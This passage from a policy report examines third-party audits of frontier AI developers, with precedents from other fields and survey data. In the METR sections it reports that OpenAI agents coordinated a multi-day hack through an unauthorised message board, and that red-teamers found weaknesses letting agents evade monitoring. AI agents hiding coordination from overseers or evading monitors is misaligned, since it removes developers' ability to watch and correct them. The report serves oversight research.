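**Limited assurance (level one)** takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch off some of the filters and run private tests for dangerous abilities. Key staff explain who reports to whom. For much else, including how the company trained the model, the auditor relies on written statements. The auditor of the imaginary company would read a description of the monitor and accept a signed assurance that it covers every agent. Brundage and colleagues consider this level achievable now.

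**Moderate assurance (level two)** takes months at least and covers the company as well as the model. The auditor sees samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use, minutes of safety decisions and details of past incidents, and interviews people in several departments. The auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. At the imaginary company, the auditor could compare the monitor's logs with the computing records and might discover a group of unmonitored agents. But the auditor must still assume that the records are genuine and the samples fair. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible by mid-year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways of protecting trade secrets.

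**High assurance (level three)** is a commitment of several years. The lead auditor has white-box access to all the company's models, brings in specialist subcontractors and may investigate anything that causes concern. Cryptographic records show where logs came from, which would make it much harder to give the auditor doctored logs. The imaginary company's auditor would no longer depend on samples the company picked.

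**Very high assurance (level four)** allows for the possibility that the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor. Verification is continuous and covers all the company's systems, computing hardware and governance. The auditor would have to rule out a secret cluster of computers running unmonitored agents. Brundage and colleagues call the result "treaty-grade" because governments could rely on it even when they distrust each other. Neither of the top two levels is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

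Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and confirm that a company has made a serious effort, but they probably won't catch a competent fraud. That is a significant limit on the audits Illinois will require from 2028, because a developer willing to break its framework may also be willing to lie about it.

An honest audit can also mislead if its scope is narrow. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a true finding about one part of a company, such as its best-known product, as a verdict on the whole company.

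### Reviews inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Private evaluators have come closest to auditing when checking developers' own risk reports. Anthropic publishes "sabotage risk reports", which assess the danger that its models will covertly undermine the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of one of these among the first audits at level one. They also mention an outside review of the safety work behind OpenAI's gpt-oss model, and an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A rival has the expertise to find faults and little reason to hide them, but it isn't impartial.

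METR (2026) reported in March that David Rein, a member of its staff, had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, many of which the company had described in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access and made employees available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had patched some of them by the time METR published. METR concluded that none severely undermined the risk report's major claims.

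In this case, a developer made a written claim, an outsider with internal access tested the systems behind it, the public learned the result, and the developer made repairs. The conclusion is carefully limited, however, because Rein tested only a subset of the systems, and a vulnerability could weaken a claim without severely undermining it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an event, the Hugging Face incident, rather than a published claim. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. They describe how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

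The original plan allowed only two days, and the data had limitations. OpenAI invited the team back twice to examine more data and run further experiments. The company deserves credit for that, but it could have refused, which would have left the public with a report based on poorer evidence.

While that inquiry was under way, METR and Redwood each lent one person to a different exercise at OpenAI. Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe it in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They spent three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August, testing the system that monitors the company's own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read OpenAI's internal code and documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s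 internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI has since said that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that statement.

The full results are in a 61-page report that went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public received a shorter account on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. Such a delay is reasonable when the findings could help someone evade a safeguard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include allowing time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to another assessment of the monitors. That assessment would be more informative if METR retested the old weaknesses as well as looking for new ones.

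Both reviews of monitoring, done in three weeks with one or two people, found faults the companies hadn't known about. That is good evidence that deep access lets outsiders find problems a developer's own staff have missed. It's weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to give the reviewers access, and a developer with worse controls might be less willing to do so.

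METR's work can also give legislators and campaigners something to act on, even when it finds no fault for the company to fix. In November, for example, it published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. NPR reports that the speed-up was significant and that the findings raised concern about how close leading companies are to AI that builds its own successors. Some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation.

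### Why auditors need to talk to staff

Employees can tell auditors about documents they would not otherwise know to request. They can also explain what logs leave out. If a log shows that a test ended early, for example, the engineer who stopped it can say whether it had crashed or the results had started to look bad. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots".

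She complained that only two of OpenAI's four embedded assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only to people on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. This helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the request.

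Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report it if the logs show the gap. Otherwise, OpenAI can decline to confirm the story, and Apollo can then tell readers only that the company declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from employees who are mistaken or have a grudge, but it also lets the company withhold facts for which there is no other evidence. Interviews may be most useful for finding those facts.

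The question of staff contact became more pressing on 9 October, when OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called this a response to a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

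The researchers reject that account. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

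OpenAI didn't say what information the three had mishandled, and Korbak said he received no further details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly right, since someone whose job is to brief an auditor can still break a confidentiality rule in doing so. The researchers also fear that what the company said about their dismissals has made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Nobody has measured that effect, but an employee who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and doesn't know which disclosures are allowed, has good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible.

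A company can reduce this problem without giving up its secrets by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. But it seeks protection from retaliation for the evaluators, and the staff who talk to them arguably need it more.

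### Payment, choice of auditor and job moves

Brundage and colleagues trace audit failures such as Enron partly to auditors that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI have only a few possible clients. An auditor with five clients that pay equal fees would lose a fifth of its income by offending any one of them, while an accountancy firm with a thousand clients would lose very little.

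Transluce works without a fee, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it still depends on OpenAI, which will decide whether the larger assessment planned for 2027 goes ahead and on what terms. A non-profit also needs other funding to pay its staff, which limits how many free audits it can do. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum proposes barring payments that depend on the findings and calls for funding that continues even when an evaluator's conclusions are unflattering, but it doesn't say who should provide that funding.

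Other business ties can matter as much as a fee. Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI will be the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest that a ban on fees wouldn't remove.

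Developers can also choose a lenient auditor, which can distort results even if every auditor is honest. If half of all competent auditors would pass a borderline safeguard, a developer assigned an auditor at random has a 50% chance of a pass. If the developer can instead sound out four auditors and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass the safeguard is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.

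Staff move in both directions between developers and auditors. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left a developer may review a former colleague's work or their own. California's new law requires a waiting period only for people who move from the audited company to the auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its assessors. Long waits have a drawback, because people who have worked at a frontier developer know where to look for problems, and few other people do.

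### Overseeing, accrediting and assigning auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be most effective against carelessness and dishonesty, because an auditor would risk losing its accreditation and not just one client. But it would mostly act after a poor audit had been done, and developers would still choose and pay their auditors.

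Accreditation works earlier, by keeping incompetent firms out. Brundage and colleagues suggest a programme with several tiers and special endorsements, so that a firm might qualify to test for biological risks but not to inspect a company's security. A buyer or a court could then tell a specialist from a consultancy that had only recently started advertising AI services. Accreditation does little to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor, since all four auditors in the example of the borderline safeguard could be accredited.

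Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh go further in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026. They want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects a fee from the industry and assigns an auditor to each audit. The developer would no longer pick the firm or pay it directly. Of the three proposals, only this one would bring the chance of a pass in the example back down from 94% to 50%. Researchers have tested a similar idea on pollution auditors in India.

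The proposal has two weaknesses. The fee is opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or legislators gave them a reason to join. Whoever controls the assignments could also steer difficult audits towards friendly firms. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will expose federal agencies to more partisan influence, which is one reason they prefer supervised private auditors to direct government testing, but that influence could reach the clearinghouse too. Random assignment among qualified firms, with a public record of each draw, would make favouritism harder.

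The three proposals are compatible, and the clearinghouse already includes accreditation. But all three need a new institution, and two depend on government action. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund independent studies of how good existing audits are and publish the results. These studies could start sooner, and developers would find it harder to hire lenient firms if those firms were publicly known.

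### Too few auditors and too little settled method

Sceptics of formal oversight can point out that there are hardly any auditors to oversee. METR took part in all three of the 2026 reviews described above, and Rein carried out the one at Anthropic and half of the monitoring exercise at OpenAI. Apollo's pilot will use six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Reviewing ten developers a year on that scale would take 20 person-years of skilled work, and Apollo is examining only whether models subvert their developer's control.

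A demanding licence could make the shortage worse by excluding small groups that do good work but can't manage the paperwork. Large consultancies would find the paperwork easier, whether or not they understood the models. Random assignment also has a drawback when skills are scarce, since the best team for a particular problem might be busy elsewhere or not be selected.

Rigid standards could also go out of date quickly. A rule written in 2024 might have required careful tests of each model shortly before release, and every developer could have passed while agents caused trouble during training. Auditors following an obsolete checklist would give the public false confidence. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want auditors to choose their own methods and change an audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

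Audit standards should probably be stricter about the terms of an audit than about its test methods. Rules on who pays, who may edit a report and what an auditor must disclose don't depend on the latest model, so they could stay in force for years. The AI Evaluator Forum has put terms of this kind into a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Test methods need more freedom, but this makes audits harder to compare, because two firms using different tests may reach different verdicts on equally safe developers.

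## Experiments and audit laws outside frontier AI

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so nobody can yet measure whether such audits change what developers do. Researchers have studied similar arrangements outside frontier AI, including one randomised trial of auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards are strong on paper. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

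*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

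- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

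Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. The table shows how many readings of particulates, an air pollutant, were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Who took the reading | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 73% | 39% |
| The engineers who repeated the measurement | 19% | 14% |

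At the plants that hired their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of particulate readings over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

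Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and capping their readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14.

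The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes plants. It warned of closure or ordered utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Plants just over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. This fits the earlier point about deterrence, that a good audit has little effect if nobody acts on it.

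Every plant in the new system got the same package of reforms, so the trial shows the effect of the whole package but not of any one part. Reported pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more candid. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the start of that year could explain the rise. They doubt that higher pay would have done much without the repeat measurements, since auditors could have kept the extra money without reporting more candidly.

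The proposed federal clearinghouse for AI audits would assign auditors and collect the money to pay them. The trial supports combining those reforms with repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy, but it doesn't show that assignment and central payment would be enough by themselves. It also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

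The same conflict of interest exists in AI, since a developer that picks and pays its auditor has the same power over that auditor as a textile plant has over its own. The solution transfers less well because there is no agreed measure of a model's safety against which to check an auditor's verdict. With emissions, two competent laboratories that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so the regulator can pay the auditor whose readings are more accurate.

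Some narrower claims could be checked this way. A second team could rerun a test of refusals on the same version of a model, or recount how many of a company's AI agents its monitoring system covers. But paying bonuses only for claims like these might encourage auditors to neglect harder questions, such as whether the model would deceive its developer. Gujarat also had many more auditors to assign than can currently examine a frontier developer, with 42 firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second.

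### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began having restaurants display their health inspection results as a letter grade at the door, where customers could see it. The restaurants were already being inspected, so the change tested the effect of publishing results without adding a new audit. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for a government body that already tests models to start publishing a grade for each one.

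Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grades by comparing Los Angeles County with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They reported in 2003 that grading had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%, and the study became a central example in research on disclosure. They also found that hygiene improved by nearly the same amount whether restaurants had to display their grades or could choose to. This might support the theory that businesses disclose good news even when no law requires it, but some restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

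Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% effect disappeared with better data and methods. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Hospital admissions would have fallen when the outbreak ended, even if restaurant hygiene had not improved. In a working paper, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

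In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and statistically insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The comparison with the southern counties is more convincing because they had the same outbreak. That leaves little support for the 20% figure, though it doesn't show that grades are useless. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improved methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a small number of outbreaks cause the vast majority of admissions.

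A grade's value also depends on the quality of the inspection behind it. Ho's earlier paper, *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in how authorities design and carry out grading.

The same statistical problem will be worse for anyone who tries to measure the effect of AI transparency laws. The catastrophes that the American state laws are meant to prevent should be much rarer than food poisoning, so several years without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the laws work. Researchers will have to rely on indirect measures, such as the share of faults reported by testers that developers fix before release. Inspectors can also write down in advance what counts as a dirty kitchen, but they can't do the same for an unsafe AI model.

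### The second audit of facial-analysis software

Companies can improve their products rapidly after auditors publish bad results about them by name. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a collection of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In early 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the results for IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, after sending them to the companies.

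*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit, 2017 | Second audit, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

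All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and all three improved most on the group they had done worst on. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This makes it less likely that the whole industry was improving anyway, and more likely that the publicity made a difference.

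The comparison is much weaker than a randomised trial because the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name, and nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Those two may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. IBM halved its error rate but still ended up closer to Kairos than to Microsoft, so publicity didn't have the same effect on every company. Both audits used the same photographs, so the companies could have tuned their software to that kind of picture. A third test with new photographs would have shown how far the improvement extended.

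Even so, the case is encouraging for academics who test AI models with ordinary accounts. The researchers needed only the access a customer has, and no law obliged the companies to respond. The audit worked partly because the result was easy to understand and hard to dispute. There was a right answer for each photograph, so anyone could compare the companies on one number, and the engineers knew what to improve.

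A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives different advice to men and women could follow the same method. The method suits tests for dangerous capabilities less well, because questions about weapons may be unsafe to publish.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City went further. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

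The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although this is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure.

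For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits posted by 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates posted by 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".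 Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors had told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer may do this because a low ratio could help someone sue it for discrimination, and the damages could be much larger than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The law may therefore have made employers least likely to publish the worst results.

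For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier study because one audit can contain many ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to include it in the 53%.

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or ethnic group of some applicants, and this missing data could have changed the results. For example, a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants didn't give their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced only 45 of 150 women and the ratio falls to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share was 28%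 if the applicants with missing data were assumed to resemble the others.

Some audits bore little relation to the tool's real effects. Auditors could use invented "test data" when an employer had too few real applicants, and at least one auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores. An employer could also rely on an audit that pooled data from several companies, even if it had contributed little of that data.

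Enforcement was weak too. In a December 2025 review of the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff phoned its helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right department.

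Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city had picked the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, so outside researchers had done much of the work of finding audits to check. But the lists included only companies that had published an audit, so the review couldn't catch employers that hadn't.

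The responsible department, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, has testified that it wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination and received no new resources to fill the gap. In response to the comptroller, it said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which carries out these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

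WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That would help with weak audits, but employers could still decide that their tools fall outside the law.

The frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem of scope. Thresholds of computing power and revenue leave a company less room to argue that it is exempt, and journalists can list the few companies large enough to qualify. Other weaknesses still apply. A developer may prefer a fine to publishing an audit that helps an injured person sue. An attorney general's office with no AI specialists could easily miss faults in a technical report, as the city department did. And an auditor with complete data can calculate an impact ratio by division, but no formula shows whether a developer has done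 enough to stop its model from helping terrorists.

### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires audits of companies that are closer in size to frontier developers. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These companies must assess their services each year for risks such as spreading illegal content, distorting elections or harming children, and take reasonable measures against the risks they find. They must also pay an independent firm to audit their compliance once a year.

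The auditor can demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and question staff. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't sell the company related services in the year before or after the audit. The auditor's final opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt them or explain what it will do instead. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but must send the complete report to the European Commission and a national regulator, with its reasons for the removals. Illinois officials, by contrast, will receive a redacted copy.

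Companies published the first of these reports in late 2024, and several had negative overall opinions. One failed obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative, whether the failure is a gap in the terms of service or neglect of a serious danger to children, so readers have to look at the individual findings. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

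Critics have focused on what the auditors measure. The Act doesn't specify how much a platform must reduce a risk, so auditors tend to check whether the company has a process and follows it. Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, has warned that audits push platforms towards standardised decisions that are easy to count, even when a difficult judgement about speech needs a different approach. Large accountancy firms, which did most of the first audits, know how to check records and internal controls but aren't necessarily experts on how a recommendation system affects teenagers.

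The Commission has taken action under the Act, but little of it can be credited to the audits. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of X's paid blue ticks, the poor state of its advert archive and the obstacles it put in researchers' way. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, in an investigation that also began before those reports. The audits may have supplied useful evidence later, but these cases don't show that an audit can start an enforcement action.

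Since October 2025 the Act has also let academics and other qualified researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data in order to study risks to society. No frontier AI law provides such a right. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes on grounds such as security or trade secrets but doesn't choose the researchers. A separate provision covers data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made such data too hard for researchers to obtain.

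A similar right could help academics study frontier models. For example, a regulator could let an approved team see the full results of a safety test that a developer had only summarised, or records of how often its safeguards failed in use. The developer could no longer refuse on the grounds that it disliked the team's earlier work. Access to model weights would be harder to arrange because a leak could be impossible to reverse, so the researchers would probably have to work on the developer's computers. The researchers and the auditors would still have to decide what counts as a safe result.

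## Surveys on whom people trust to test AI

An audit can reassure the public only if people know about it and believe the auditor. Pollsters have asked Americans and Britons who should check AI, and researchers have run experiments on whether a certification label makes people trust a system more.

### Experts, government or the company

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 survey of American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Of those surveyed, 72% wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. These shares add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one tester, and those who chose experts didn't necessarily oppose government testing.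 There was no clear favourite for writing the rules, with 54% choosing the government and 53% choosing companies working together.

Other American polls have asked whom people trust with decisions about AI, a broader question than who should test it. Fathom (2025), an AI governance organisation, asked about governing the technology. Anthropic (2026) hired the pollster YouGov to ask who should decide how companies develop and use AI. Two polls from June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), made people choose between the government and the companies.

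| Survey | Sample and date | Subject of the question | Independent experts | Federal government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, reported by Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | Who should test AI before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom | 2,036 Americans, August–September 2025 | Whom they trust to govern AI | 56% | 35% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, November–December 2025 | Whom they trust to decide how AI is developed and used | 43% | 20% | 15% |
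| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them | Not offered | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Whom they trust more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model is safe | Not offered | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

Independent experts came first in all three surveys that included them as an option. The order of companies and the federal government is less certain. Companies were 15 points ahead in Fathom's survey and five points behind in Anthropic's, although the surveys took place only a few months apart. Anthropic's large sample gives its survey a margin of error of 0.6 points, but sample size doesn't correct for differences in the questions asked. Anthropic also has an interest in how people see AI companies, though it published a result in which AI companies came last among the institutions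 it asked about.

"Independent experts" may score well in these surveys partly because the phrase is vague. It could mean an academic with an ordinary user account, a METR employee working at OpenAI on terms OpenAI agreed to, or an accountancy firm paid by the developer. A respondent who trusts one of these may not trust the others.

Trust in government testers may depend on who is in power. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, taken under a Republican president, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported government testing, though a nine-point gap between two groups of about 350 people could be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans were also the group most likely to trust the government over Anthropic, by 38% to 9%.

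*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring that people use AI safely, 58% chose an independent regulator and the same share chose the companies developing it. People aged 18 to 44 preferred the companies, and those over 55 preferred a regulator. These answers don't show whom people trust to test AI, because someone may hold a company responsible for safety and still want somebody else to do the testing.

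A later poll of 1,928 British adults suggests that many people do feel this way about AI. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, reports that 82% supported mandatory safety testing and 51% didn't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. But 84% were also concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. A government tester that relies on developers' goodwill, as AISI does, might therefore struggle to win these people over, however good its tests are. (Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which commissioned the poll and argues for stronger regulation.)

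*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (2024) surveyed opinion on systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Respondents with less trust in the police or in AI were more supportive of a ban, but neither kind of trust had a detectable effect on demand for mandatory audits. So a developer can't tell how much the public distrusts it from a poll showing strong support for audits.

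### How wording changes the answer

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions put to the same voters. Support was lowest for letting government experts test advanced models for national security risks, and highest for compulsory safeguards when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute is right to emphasise that oversight won every time, but opposing campaigners could cite figures 19 points apart from the same poll.

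Some of the questions also describe different policies. For example, 71% backed a bill requiring companies to conduct safety tests before releasing their most powerful systems. A company could comply by using its own staff, so this isn't evidence of support for outside testers. A separate question about government review is more useful here. Voters preferred compulsory review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

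The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports 20-to-1 support for White House safety procedures. On the AI Policy Institute's most similar question, voters favored a formal review before release by about 3.4 to 1 (65% to 19%). Those voters had just read that such a review could create red tape and give officials too much control, which may explain part of the difference.

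Leaving out a "not sure" option can also inflate support, because people with no opinion have to choose a side. Verasight, which didn't offer that option, found that 89% of Americans would require independent, third-party evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share would make companies publish their safety test results. When the AI Policy Institute let voters say they weren't sure, between 12% and 20% did so on most of its questions about oversight.

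### Trust without much knowledge

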